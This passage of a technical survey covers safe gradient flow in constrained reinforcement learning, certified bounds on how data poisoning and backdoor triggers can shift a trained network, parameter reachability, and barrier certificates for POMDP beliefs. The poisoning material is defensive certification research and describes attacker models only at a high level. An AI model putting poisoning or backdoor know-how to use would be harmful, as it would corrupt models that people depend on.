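| Primal–dual, multiplier starts at 0 | −52.99 (26.68%) | −60.54 (2.17%) |
| Primal–dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.53 (85.37%) | −60.66 (83.28%) |
| CPO | −41.33 (99.88%) | −61.52 (99.72%) |
| Safe gradient flow | −39.95 (99.96%) | −48.01 (99.83%) |

The advantage over CPO is more in reward than in safety, and the safety guarantee is weak. If later costs are not discounted, the constraint for the free-moving robot guarantees only that an episode avoids collisions with a probability of at least about 1 − 0.01 × 50, or 50 per cent. The wheeled robot's constraint uses 0.05 instead of 0.01, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. Actual collisions may have been much rarer than these bounds allow.

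*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents a second algorithm, which reuses episodes from earlier policies. It weights each episode by how likely its actions are under the current policy relative to the policy that generated them. In the navigation task, it converged in fewer updates than CPO and the first algorithm, but only when the weights were limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. Limiting the weights biases the estimates, but the safety theorem assumes unbiased estimates.

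In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to biased estimates, including those of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone in simulation, then ran the policies on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that some of the theorems' assumptions do not hold in that implementation, so the demonstrations are evidence that the method is practical, but its guarantee does not apply to them.

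### Constraints estimated from samples

The 2026 theorem allows each update a failure probability p. Over K updates from a safe start, with probability at least 1 − Kp, the constraint value c(w) never exceeds

b + ε + (√d·b′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lη))

Here d is the number of parameters, b is the largest bias in the estimate of c, b′ is the largest bias in any component of its gradient, and ε is the allowed sampling error. To keep c(w) ≤ 0, a trainer can tighten the constraint by this amount in advance. If the first policy is unsafe, the constraint violation decays to the same level.

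The price is the number of episodes. If no component of a sampled gradient exceeds B′ in size, the theorem requires N to be at least

2d·B′²·ln(4d/p) / ε²

For 800 parameters, B′ = 1, ε = 0.1 and a total failure probability of 5 per cent over 1,500 updates, the bound gives about 2.9 million episodes per update. The navigation experiments used 100. Even with 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4 per cent of policies exceeded the limit, so the bound seems very cautious for that task. However, the theorem does not guarantee this low rate with so few episodes, so the evidence for it is only experimental.

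Bias is a worse problem for large networks because more episodes do not reduce it. With a million parameters and a bias of 0.01 in each gradient component, √d·b′ is 10. If α and β − Lη are both 1, the permitted violation is at least 50. This bound is useless for a constraint on the probability of an accident, which cannot exceed 1.

### When the program has no solution

The program always has a solution when w is safe, because v = 0 satisfies every constraint. It may have no solution when the learner is outside C, or when sampling errors make it appear to be. With one constraint and the quadratic term, a solution exists exactly when ‖∇c‖² ≥ 2αβc. This condition fails when the violation is large and the gradient is close to zero.

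Constraints can also contradict one another. Suppose w must lie between 0.95 and 1, and the learner is at 0.97. If an estimation error changes the upper limit to 0.9, one condition requires a velocity of at most −0.07α and the other requires at least −0.02α, so no velocity satisfies both.

When the program for one constraint has no solution, Mestres and colleagues use v = −∇c/β, computed with the estimated gradient. This velocity comes closest to satisfying the condition, but their safety theorem assumes that this case never occurs.

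A limit on the correcting input can also make the condition impossible to meet. In the one-parameter example, α = 1 requires u = 3 at w = 0. If u cannot exceed 2, the condition fails there, even though w is far from the boundary and u = 2 is enough to hold w at 1. Setting α = 2 solves the problem, because the condition then never requires u to exceed 2. Ong and colleagues study programs that choose a multiplier for α together with the input at each instant.

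### Writing safety as an inequality on weights

Everything so far assumes a function c whose value and gradient the trainer can compute or estimate. Some constraints are easy to write, such as a limit on ‖w‖², but they say little about what a network does. A constraint on behaviour has to pass through the policy and its surroundings. The 2026 work allows

c(w) = P(the agent leaves a chosen set of states during an episode) − q

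where q is the accident probability that the designer accepts. This expresses the requirement directly, whereas a limit on expected total cost can at best imply it. But the probability refers to the environment that produced the episodes. If that was a simulator, c(w) ≤ 0 is a statement about the simulator.

Keeping the parameters in the safe set also does not prevent every accident during training. With q = 0.01, the navigation experiment's 150,000 episodes could include about 1,500 accidents even if every policy satisfied the constraint.

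The chosen set can be the floor space without obstacles for a robot, but for a chatbot it would have to contain all harmless conversations. A developer could approximate it with a collection of prompts and an automatic judge, and define c as the share of answers the judge rejects, minus a limit. The method could then keep that share low on those prompts, but it would guarantee nothing about other prompts or about harmful answers the judge accepts. If rejected answers score well on the training objective, the constrained optimum lies on the boundary of the safe set, where a small error in c can make an unsafe network count as safe.

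## Computing which parameters training can reach

Reachability analysis computes which parameters training could produce, treating the training data as an input that may contain errors or an attacker's changes. It does not modify the update, whereas the safe gradient flow does so to keep the parameters in a chosen set. If every parameter vector in an over-approximation of the reachable set classifies an image correctly, no admissible change to the data can make the trained model misclassify that image.

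### One uncertain label

With x = 1 and η = 0.1, the least-squares learner has the update

w(t+1) = w(t) − 0.1(w(t) − y) = 0.9w(t) + 0.1y

Suppose w starts at 0 and each label y can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. At every step, w is lowest if all the labels so far were 0.9 and highest if they were all 1.1, so the reachable set after 10 steps is the interval from 0.586 to 0.716, which has width 0.13. The width never exceeds 0.2, because each step shrinks earlier differences by 10 per cent.

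Interval arithmetic bounds each part of a formula separately. If w lies between L and U, the gradient w − y lies between L − 1.1 and U − 0.9, and the first form of the update gives

new L = L − 0.1(U − 0.9) and new U = U − 0.1(L − 1.1)

The new upper end combines the largest w with a gradient computed from the smallest w, even though w has the same value in both places. Each update changes the interval's width from W to 1.1W + 0.02, so the interval keeps growing even though the true set converges.

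| Steps | True width | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.319 |
| 50 | 0.199 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 2,756 |

Smaller steps do not help if training takes proportionally more of them. Twenty steps with η = 0.05 give a width of 0.33. The form 0.9w + 0.1y avoids the problem because w appears only once, but the gradient of a neural network has no such simple form.

### The algorithm line by line

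*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) applies interval arithmetic to whole training runs. Its algorithm, Abstract Gradient Training, trains a network as usual while also keeping a lower bound w_L and an upper bound w_U for every parameter.

The user first specifies what an attacker may do. A bounded attacker can alter up to n examples, moving the features of each by at most ε and its label by at most ν. Flipping class labels is a special case. An unbounded attacker can add or remove up to n examples of any kind. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

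1. Line 3 sets w_L and w_U equal to the initial parameters, which are known exactly.
2. Lines 4 to 7 go through the batches and take the ordinary gradient step on the unaltered data. This produces the model that the user will keep.
3. Line 8 defines the set of all average gradients that the batch could produce, over every allowed change to the batch and every parameter vector between w_L and w_U. The interval accounts for the poisoning of earlier batches.
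4. Line 9 computes bounds g_L and g_U that enclose this set.
5. Line 10 moves the interval: w_L becomes w_L − ηg_U, and w_U becomes w_U − ηg_L.
6. Line 13 returns the trained parameters and the final interval.

The proof is by induction. If the interval contains every reachable parameter vector before a batch, it still does after the batch. For the one-parameter learner, line 10 is exactly the interval calculation above, including the 10 per cent growth per step.

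Most of the computation happens in line 9. For each example, the algorithm passes intervals forwards through the network to bound its outputs, then backwards to bound the gradient. Interval multiplication takes at most four times as much computation as ordinary multiplication. For the forward pass, Sosnin and colleagues also adapt CROWN, a method that encloses each activation function between two straight lines, to networks with uncertain weights. CROWN tends to give tighter bounds than plain intervals for deep networks but looser ones for shallow, wide networks, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound.

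The algorithm next combines the examples. Let δ_i be the upper bound on one component of example i's gradient if the attacker leaves that example alone, and let δ̃_i be the bound if the attacker alters it. For a batch of b examples,

g_U = (1/b) (Σ δ_i + the sum of the n largest values of δ̃_i − δ_i)

The algorithm picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker must alter the same n examples for all of them, so the bound is looser but still valid. If the attacker is unbounded, they could insert an example with an arbitrarily large gradient, so the trainer must clip every gradient component to between −κ and κ, which changes the training.

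The formula shows why large batches help. Suppose the one-parameter learner averages over 100 examples with x = 1 and y = 1, and the attacker can move five of the labels by 0.1. After 10 steps the computed interval has width 0.016 instead of 0.32. The interval still grows by 10 per cent per step, so it too eventually becomes useless if training is long.

### From parameters to predictions

To certify a prediction, the user bounds the network's score for each class over all parameters in the final interval. If the lower bound for one class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, every reachable model predicts that class. For a backdoor attack, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers an error, the calculation must also allow the input to vary.

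This differs from verifying a finished network, whose weights are fixed. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) bounds a network's outputs when its inputs, weights and biases all lie in intervals. The method first bounds the derivatives of each output, then evaluates the network at two opposite corners of the box of uncertain values and widens the result where a derivative could have either sign. In simulations, it gave tighter bounds, ran faster and used less memory than a symbolic method that often performs better when only the inputs are uncertain. Meyer's rule gives the true interval when applied to the one-parameter update as a whole, because both derivatives are positive.

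The certificate from Abstract Gradient Training holds for one initialisation and one order of the data. If the target parameters w* lie outside its final interval, no allowed change to the data makes that training run end at w*. A target inside the interval may still be unreachable.

### What the experiments certified

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the last two, they trained only the dense layers at the end of a convolutional network that they had pretrained on other data.

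| Task | Trained part | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | One hidden layer of 50 units | 1 pass through 2.05 million examples, in batches of 10,000 |
| Handwritten digits | Classifier on 32 features | 3 passes, in batches of 60,000 |
| Retinal scans | Dense layers | 2 passes, in batches of 6,000 |
| Steering angles | Dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | 2 passes, in batches of 10,000 |

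The training was unusually short. The digits dataset has 60,000 examples, so three passes in batches of 60,000 amount to three gradient steps.

On the retinal scans, half of each batch came from a rare disease class that an attacker might have mislabelled. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 of these 3,000 labels could be wrong. If the attacker could alter features instead, changes larger than 0.02 to about 500 images were enough to remove the benefit. The backdoor result was weaker. Even without poisoned data, the certified accuracy fell below 50 per cent when the test images could change by 0.009.

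On the digits, Abstract Gradient Training certified more predictions than randomised smoothing, an earlier method for linear models, but only when the attacker could flip few labels. It never did better than deep partition aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so that one poisoned example can affect only one vote. The 3,000 models in that comparison took about 20 hours to train, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

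Sosnin and colleagues say the running time is usually less than twice that of ordinary training, but their measurements range from 1.3 times for steering to almost 10 times for the retinal scans. When they ran random attacks, the resulting models stayed within the bounds. This is a weak test of how tight the bounds are, because a deliberate attack could do much more damage.

### Exact reachable sets

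In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the looseness is avoidable. They trained a classifier with 10 parameters on 128 points, in 14 batches, and allowed an attacker to flip one label. They wrote the training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker flips a given label. Solving it gives the true minimum and maximum of each parameter. The widths below are summed over all 10 parameters.

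| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact solution, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact solution of the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Interval arithmetic gave a result 22 times too wide. Solving each batch exactly removed less than half of the excess, because it still replaces the reachable set with a box after every batch. A box discards the relationships between parameters. For example, if every training input is (1, 1) and w starts at (0, 0), the two parameters always stay equal, but any box that contains (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) also contains (0, 0.5).

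Trying all 128 possible flips confirmed that each exact bound matches the result of some flip. Enumeration is also easier for a single flip, but allowing up to five flips among 100 labels gives about 79 million possibilities.

The 2025 work also covers removing training examples. A company could use it to check whether a prediction would stay the same after retraining without the data of up to n users, and keep the model online while deletion requests are pending.

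*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) adds the test examples to the same program, so that the solver maximises the damage directly. The solver tracks the damage from the worst attack it has found and a proven limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact. On a two-dimensional problem with 100 training points, the solver reached this point within an hour only for fewer than six flipped labels. With more flips, the proven limit was still a valid certificate. Earlier methods based on over-approximation could not certify any prediction in these experiments. All the models had a single linear layer, so exact certification remains far from practical for large networks.

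An exact method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that computing how robust one prediction is to changed labels is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. They compute upper and lower bounds instead, because no known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

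Some attackers can also respond to the model as it learns, for instance when a company keeps updating it from users' feedback. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes limits on the damage such attackers can do and uses them to design more robust learning algorithms. An adaptive attacker can choose a new altered label each time training uses an example, so the attacker's reachable set is at least as large as that of someone who poisons a fixed dataset in advance.

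### Labels as control inputs

The trainer can also use altered data to help the learner, as Andersson and colleagues do in Controlled Descent Training. Let y be the true labels and a(t) the corrections to them at step t, and let the state ŷ be the vector of the network's outputs on its r training examples. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the parameters. For the squared loss and small steps,

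ŷ(t+1) ≈ ŷ(t) − ηΘ(ŷ(t) − y − a(t)), where Θ = JJᵀ

The matrix Θ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry in row i and column j measures how much training on example j changes the output for example i. Andersson and colleagues keep Θ fixed at its initial value, which makes the system linear.

For a linear system, stability and reachability are questions about matrices. Without corrections, the outputs stay bounded if no eigenvalue of I − ηΘ is larger than 1 in size. For reachability, Andersson and colleagues use the Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test, which requires the matrix

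[ zI − (I − ηΘ), ηΘ ]

to have rank r for every complex number z. In this system, the test amounts to checking whether Θ is invertible. If it is, a single step with suitable labels can bring the linearised outputs to any values, although the labels may have to be enormous.

Andersson and colleagues choose the corrections by minimising the total squared error plus 0.1 times the total squared correction. The solution is a fixed feedback rule, computed once before training, that acts like a separate learning rate for each eigenvector of Θ. The rule removes 29 per cent of the error per step along eigenvectors where ordinary training would remove 10 per cent, and it reduces the error to about 2 per cent along those where ordinary training would overshoot and double it.

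They tested the method on house prices from Ames, Iowa, with 357 training examples and three network shapes. These are the validation errors (mean squared error, in thousandths) for a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units, averaged over 10 runs:

| Learning rate | Gradient descent | Controlled Descent Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | diverged in every run | 150.01 |
| 0.1 | 3.04 (three runs diverged) | 1.95 |
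| 0.01 | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| 0.001 | 5.90 | 3.72 |

The method was less sensitive to the learning rate and had the lowest error overall. However, Andersson and colleagues compared it only with plain gradient descent, not with other methods that adapt the learning rate to each direction. At a learning rate of 1, the outputs ended up further from the labels than they started, because the true Θ changed too quickly for the linear approximation. In a second test, on 256 photographs of cats and dogs, both methods performed poorly because there were so few training images.

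### What unreachable outputs reveal about the data

All the house-price runs passed the reachability test. If a run fails the test, some nonzero vector q satisfies Θq = 0, and q·ŷ stays constant in the linearised system whatever the labels are. For example, two identical inputs give q = (1, −1), because their outputs are always equal.

The same test can find conflicts between examples whose inputs are all different. Suppose a linear model has the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third output is always the sum of the first two, so q = (1, 1, −1). The labels 1, 1 and 2 are consistent, but the labels 1, 1 and 3 conflict, and training on them converges to the outputs 4/3, 4/3 and 8/3. The quantity q·(y − ŷ) measures the part of the conflict that training cannot remove. The cause may be bad labels or a model that is too simple, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

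Andersson and colleagues call training stabilisable if the unreachable part of the state converges by itself, and they give duplicate inputs with equal labels as an example. Strictly speaking, this part does not converge, because each unreachable direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and the error along it never changes. Training on duplicates with equal labels works because that error is zero from the start.

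### Targets that no data can reach

Even if the data can produce any outputs, they may be unable to produce a particular parameter vector. Take the two-weight network again, now written f(x) = uvx. Its loss depends on u and v only through the product uv. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to that product, the gradient flow is

du/dt = −gv and dv/dt = −gu

and therefore

d/dt (u² − v²) = −2guv + 2guv = 0

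The data affect only g, which cancels, so no choice of data can change u² − v², even if the teacher picks new examples at every instant. This quantity is 0 at (1, 1) and 3 at (2, 1), so the minimum time from (1, 1) to (2, 1) is infinite. The flow can reach (√2, √2), which has the same product as (2, 1) and computes the same function.

A box can fail to show this, because if the data can take the parameters from (1, 1) to (2, 2), any box that contains both points also contains (2, 1). The function B = (u² − v²)² − 1 is a barrier certificate that does rule out the target, because it is −1 at the start, 8 at the target and constant along every trajectory.

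In this example, the starting point also limits which functions the model can learn. Starting from (1, 1), u and v stay equal and positive, so the model can never learn a negative slope. To reach one, the parameters would have to pass through (0, 0), where both velocities are zero whatever the data. Starting from (2, 1), the parameters stay on the curve u² − v² = 3, along which uv takes every real value.

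Gradient descent with finite steps instead multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g² at each step. If the quantity starts at zero it stays there, so (2, 1) is still unreachable from (1, 1). Other values can change. For example, a single step with ηg = 1 takes (2, 1) to (1, −1), which reduces the quantity from 3 to 0. With η = 0.01 and g no larger than 1 in magnitude, a step changes the quantity by at most 0.01 per cent.

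Larger networks have many such conserved quantities. In a network with units of the form max(x, 0), multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Du, Hu and Lee proved in 2018 that gradient flow therefore conserves, for each hidden unit, the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. With one input, one output and 100 hidden units, such a network has 301 parameters, but from a typical starting point the flow stays on a 201-dimensional surface. A target parameter chosen at random is almost certainly not on that surface.

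This gives little protection against an attacker who cares only about what the network does. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are not all zero, some c rescales them to match the conserved value without changing the function the network computes. For the target (2, 1), c = 1/√2 gives (√2, √2). The rescaled target may still be unreachable for other reasons, such as limits on the data.

Finding all the conserved quantities is a problem in nonlinear control. At any moment the data may be able to push the parameters in only a few directions, but alternating between them can move the parameters in a new one, much as a driver moves a car sideways by going back and forth while turning the wheel. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré showed in 2023 how to account for these combined movements and count the independent conserved quantities. They found no new ones in the networks with max(x, 0) units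 that they tested. In 2024 they showed that these networks lose all their conserved quantities when training uses momentum.

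## Belief reachability and safety certificates for POMDPs

In a POMDP, the state is the agent's belief about a situation it cannot see. Observations change this belief much as training examples change a network's parameters, so Lyapunov-type functions and barrier certificates can also bound the beliefs the agent may reach.

### The belief update

A POMDP has finite sets of hidden states, actions and observations. Taking action a in state q leads to state q′ with probability T(q, a, q′), and the agent then receives observation z with probability O(q′, a, z). Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into the new belief

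b′(q′) = O(q′, a, z) Σ T(q, a, q′) b(q) / N_a(b, z)

where the sum runs over all states q. The sum predicts where the system has moved, and the factor O gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. N_a(b, z) is the total probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. A policy chooses each action from the current belief.

Suppose a machine has two states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and a sensor then reports the state correctly with probability 0.8. There are no actions to choose from. If b is the belief in state 1, a reading of "1" changes it to

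b′ = (4 + 32b) / (13 + 24b)

Starting from 0.5, a run of such readings raises the belief to 0.8, 0.919, 0.953 and 0.962, converging to the value where b′ = b, which is (19 + √745)/48 ≈ 0.9645. Each reading adds evidence, but the machine may have switched since the last one, and at 0.9645 the two effects cancel. From any given belief, a reading of "2" leads to a lower belief than a reading of "1", and for either reading, a higher belief beforehand leads to a higher belief afterward. Therefore no sequence of readings can take the belief above 0.9645 or, by symmetry, below 0.0355.

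Every point between these limits has reachable beliefs arbitrarily close to it. A reading of "1" maps the interval onto the part from 0.371 to 0.9645, and a reading of "2" maps it onto the part from 0.0355 to 0.629. The claim follows because these parts overlap and each update brings any two beliefs closer together in log-odds (the logarithm of b/(1 − b)).

### Why solvers depend on reachable beliefs

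Solving a POMDP usually means finding a policy with a high expected total discounted reward, for some discount factor γ below 1. The expected reward of a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief. Point-based solvers compute good plans at a finite sample of beliefs and reuse them at nearby beliefs.

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun bounded the error that this causes in their method, point-based value iteration. Suppose every reachable belief is within δ of a sample, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability. If each reward lies between R_min and R_max, the error is at most

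(R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the size of the total reward, and the other from errors that accumulate over repeated updates. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the total reward is at most 20, and δ = 0.0025 keeps the error below 1. In the two-state example, this takes 372 evenly spaced samples, compared with 400 to cover every belief from 0 to 1.

The saving can be much larger when there are more states. The covering number of a set is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Lee, Rong and Hsu showed that a POMDP's solution can be approximated in time polynomial in the covering number of its reachable beliefs. SARSOP, a solver by Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, concentrates on the even smaller set of beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. It estimates this set as it runs, using upper and lower bounds on the achievable reward to drop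 unpromising actions.

The reachable beliefs are usually unknown in advance, which makes a solver's convergence hard to judge. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) proposes enclosing the reachable beliefs in a simpler set without solving the POMDP.

### Enclosing the reachable beliefs

Ahmadi and colleagues write the belief update as a switched system:

b(t) = f_a(b(t−1), z(t))

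Each action a selects a different update rule f_a, and the observation z acts as a disturbance. The analysis can cover every sequence of actions or only those a given policy produces. A policy divides the beliefs into regions and assigns one action to each region.

Their first theorem uses a function V of the belief and its sublevel set, which contains all beliefs with V(b) ≤ 1. If the initial belief is in this set and

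V(f_a(b, z)) < V(b) for every a, every z and every b in the set

then the belief never leaves the set. The conclusion does follow, but no continuous V can satisfy the condition. The sublevel set is compact, so V has a smallest value somewhere in it. An update from that belief would have to make V smaller still while staying in the set, which is impossible.

Replacing < with ≤ does not solve the problem. In the two-state example, V would have to keep its smallest value at every belief reachable from a belief where it is smallest. Those reachable beliefs come arbitrarily close to every point between 0.0355 and 0.9645, so a polynomial V would be constant and its sublevel set would contain every belief. The difficulty is that a decreasing function suits a state that settles down, and this belief keeps moving as long as readings arrive.

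Forward invariance requires less:

V(b) ≤ 1 implies V(f_a(b, z)) ≤ 1 for every a and z

V can now rise inside the set. For the two-state example, V(b) = (b − 0.5)²/0.47² satisfies this condition. The first reading raises V from 0 to 0.41, but V never exceeds 1, so the belief stays between 0.03 and 0.97.

A sum-of-squares (SOS) program can find the proof. Let x = b − 0.5. A reading of "1" changes x to x′ = (20x + 7.5)/(24x + 25), and up to rounding

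0.47²(24x + 25)² − (20x + 7.5)² = 320(0.47² − x²) + 47.2(x − 0.37)² + 4.7

The left-hand side is (24x + 25)²(0.47² − x′²). If x is between −0.47 and 0.47, the right-hand side is positive, so x′ is in that range too. Replacing x with −x covers a reading of "2". The computer has to find the multiplier 320 and write the remainder as a sum of squares. Repeating the search with smaller sets lowers the upper limit on the belief towards the true value of 0.9645.

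The same approach works for other POMDPs because the numerator and denominator of the belief update are both linear in b. If V is a polynomial of degree d, multiplying the condition by N_a(b, z)^d removes the fractions.

### Barrier certificates with a deadline

For safety, Ahmadi and colleagues require the total belief in a set of unsafe states to be at most λ at a chosen time τ. Their barrier certificate B depends on time as well as on the belief:

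B(τ, b) > 0 for every belief b that violates the limit

B(0, b₀) < 0

B(t, f_a(b, z)) ≤ B(t−1, b) for t = 1, …, τ and every a, z and b

As with any barrier certificate, B stays negative, so the belief cannot violate the limit at time τ. This theorem is sound, and the argument about the smallest value does not apply to it because B can be a different function of the belief at each step.

Suppose state 1 of the machine is unsafe, λ = 0.95 and τ = 2. One certificate is

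B(2, b) = b − 0.95

B(1, b) = (4 + 32b)/(13 + 24b) − 0.95

B(0, b) = (36 + 224b)/(53 + 216b) − 0.95

B(t, b) is the amount by which the belief would exceed 0.95 at the deadline if all remaining readings were "1". A reading of "1" leaves B unchanged and a reading of "2" lowers it. B(0, 0.5) is about −0.03, so the belief is within the 0.95 limit after two readings. No certificate exists for τ = 3, because three readings of "1" take the belief to 0.953.

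The same conditions can limit the total reward, or the total cost if R measures cost. The user sets a cap for each step so that the caps add up to the desired limit, and treats a belief as unsafe if its reward or cost exceeds the current cap. This works only if B is positive on the unsafe beliefs at every step. The conditions in the 2019 paper require that only at time τ, although the proof also uses the caps at all earlier steps.

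A limit on the belief is also different from a limit on the chance of an accident. In the two-state example, the belief in the unsafe state never exceeds 0.9645, but the machine is almost certain to enter that state eventually. The chance that it has avoided the state so far starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 10 per cent with each step.

In *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018), Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues had already applied the method to models whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. They treat the unknown probabilities as another disturbance and require that B not rise for any value in the intervals.

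### Splitting the certificate

To make the search easier, Ahmadi and colleagues propose finding one barrier function per action and taking a weighted average of them. But they require each function to be non-increasing under every action, so any one of them is already a complete certificate, and the split doesn't make the search easier.

The certificate for a given policy uses one function B_i per region of beliefs, and each B_i must be non-increasing only for updates that start in region i. This saves work but leaves a gap in the proof, because no condition relates B_i to B_j when the belief moves from region i to region j.

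A small example shows that the theorem fails. A system has two states and uninformative observations, and b is the probability that the belief assigns to state 1. The policy swaps the states when b ≤ 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. Beliefs with b > 0.7 are unsafe. The functions are B₁ = −1 for the region b ≤ 0.5 and B₂ = b − 0.6 for the region b > 0.5. Both are negative at the initial belief, b = 0.2. B₂ is positive at every unsafe belief, and the first region contains no unsafe beliefs. Neither function increases during an update from its own region. All the theorem's conditions therefore hold, yet the first swap moves b from 0.2 to 0.8, which is unsafe.

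An extra condition closes the gap. Whenever an update from region i lands in region j,

B_j(t, f_a(b, z)) ≤ B_i(t−1, b)

where a is the action for region i. In the example, B₂ is 0.2 after the swap and B₁ was −1 before it, so the condition correctly rejects this pair of functions. The theorem that uses one Lyapunov function per region needs a similar condition.

### Advertising and machine teaching

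The first case study in the 2019 paper models a live-streaming site. A viewer's interest is low, medium or high, but the site sees only whether the number of likes is small, medium or large. It shows advertisements when its belief that interest is low or medium exceeds 0.5. Ahmadi and colleagues examined whether the site, starting with equal belief in all three levels, could ever become certain that interest is high. Their enclosing set included this belief when they used polynomials of degree one but excluded it when they used degree three, and the exclusion agreed with simulations.

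The optimisation problem behind these sets still requires V not to rise, so the curves are better treated as numerical evidence than as a proof, but the conclusion is correct. Even if the site's belief that the viewer is highly interested were already 1, the probability of high interest at the next step would be at most 0.7. Seeing many likes would then raise the belief to 0.924, and checking the other extreme beliefs shows that no single update can produce a higher value. The example is a modest test of the method because this calculation takes only a few lines and covers every policy.

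The second case study treats a student as the POMDP. *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* (Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach. The hidden state is the student's current hypothesis, the teacher's actions are training examples and the observations are the student's answers. The hypotheses are the squares of a 4 × 4 grid. Each example rules out a square, and the student moves to the nearest remaining square, breaking ties at random.

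The goal is for the belief in the target hypothesis to be at least λ after τ examples. Beliefs below λ at that point are "unsafe", so a barrier certificate proves that teaching succeeds by the deadline. The researchers compared two existing teachers. Myopic chooses the example that gives the target the best worst-case rank among the student's remaining hypotheses, while Ada-L leads the student through intermediate hypotheses. For each teacher, with the student starting at (1, 1), they lowered τ from 16 until they could no longer find a certificate of degree two.

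| Target | Teacher | λ | Smallest τ with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Myopic | 0.6 | 9 |
| (3, 3) | Myopic | 0.8 | 11 |
| (3, 3) | Ada-L | 0.8 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | Ada-L | 0.9 | 7 |
| (3, 4) | Myopic | 0.55 | 15 |
| (3, 4) | Myopic | 0.8 | none found |
| (3, 4) | Ada-L | 0.8 | 9 |
| (3, 4) | Ada-L | 0.9 | 10 |

Each number is an upper bound on the time one given teacher needs, not necessarily the minimum time. Another teacher might be faster, and a certificate of higher degree might prove a shorter time for the same teacher. Finding the fastest teacher is a separate optimal control problem, which Lessard and colleagues study for a gradient learner.

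The guarantees have two weaknesses. The search used the per-region conditions, which do not cover moves between regions. The model also has only 16 hidden states, one per hypothesis, although the student's next move depends on all the squares that earlier examples ruled out. A state that also recorded those squares could take up to 16 × 2¹⁵ = 524,288 values. In simulated lessons, Ada-L also did better than Myopic, which supports the ranking but not the exact numbers.

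### Reaching a goal with no deadline

If a robot needs to reach a charging station, however long it takes, the quantity of interest is the highest probability of ever reaching it, with no discounting. If the robot could see its state, an algorithm could compute this probability in polynomial time. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that, for POMDPs, no algorithm can always tell whether it is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed. However, algorithms can approximate the highest probability of staying safe forever in every POMDP.

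Discounting avoids the difficulty by changing the problem. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* that a goal reached with probability p after n steps contributes only γⁿp. They ran SARSOP on a 20 × 20 grid where the true probability of reaching the goal is about 0.78. With γ = 0.95 it returned bounds of 0.028 and 0.049, so even the upper bound was far too low. With γ = 0.999 the bounds were 0.709 and 0.721, much closer but still too low. In a navigation problem where the robot also has to refuel, moving γ closer to 1 left bounds of 0.20 and 0.98 after 15 minutes.

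Ho and colleagues developed HSVI-RP, which computes sound upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching the goal, without discounting. Loops are the main obstacle. If two beliefs lead back to each other, each can keep the other's upper bound at 1 even if neither leads to the goal. The algorithm therefore keeps a graph of the beliefs it has explored. It periodically resets their upper bounds to low values and recalculates them from the bounds at the graph's frontier, so that beliefs in a loop no longer keep each other's bounds high. The lower bound converges to the true probability if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but the upper bound may never converge.

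The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute sound bounds by exploring or discretising part of the belief space, but the bounds need not converge. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives an example where the bounds are tight because the beliefs are simple. According to *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), Storm often performs poorly on safety objectives because it does not guarantee a safe policy from the beliefs where its exploration stops.

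Fijalkow and colleagues instead restrict the class of POMDPs. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. An agent that learns the state therefore knows it from then on, and the number of states it considers possible never grows. For this class, their algorithm approximates the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal to any desired accuracy. The class includes problems in which the agent does not know which of several fully visible environments it is in. It excludes the two-state machine, where an agent that is certain of the state becomes uncertain after one step.

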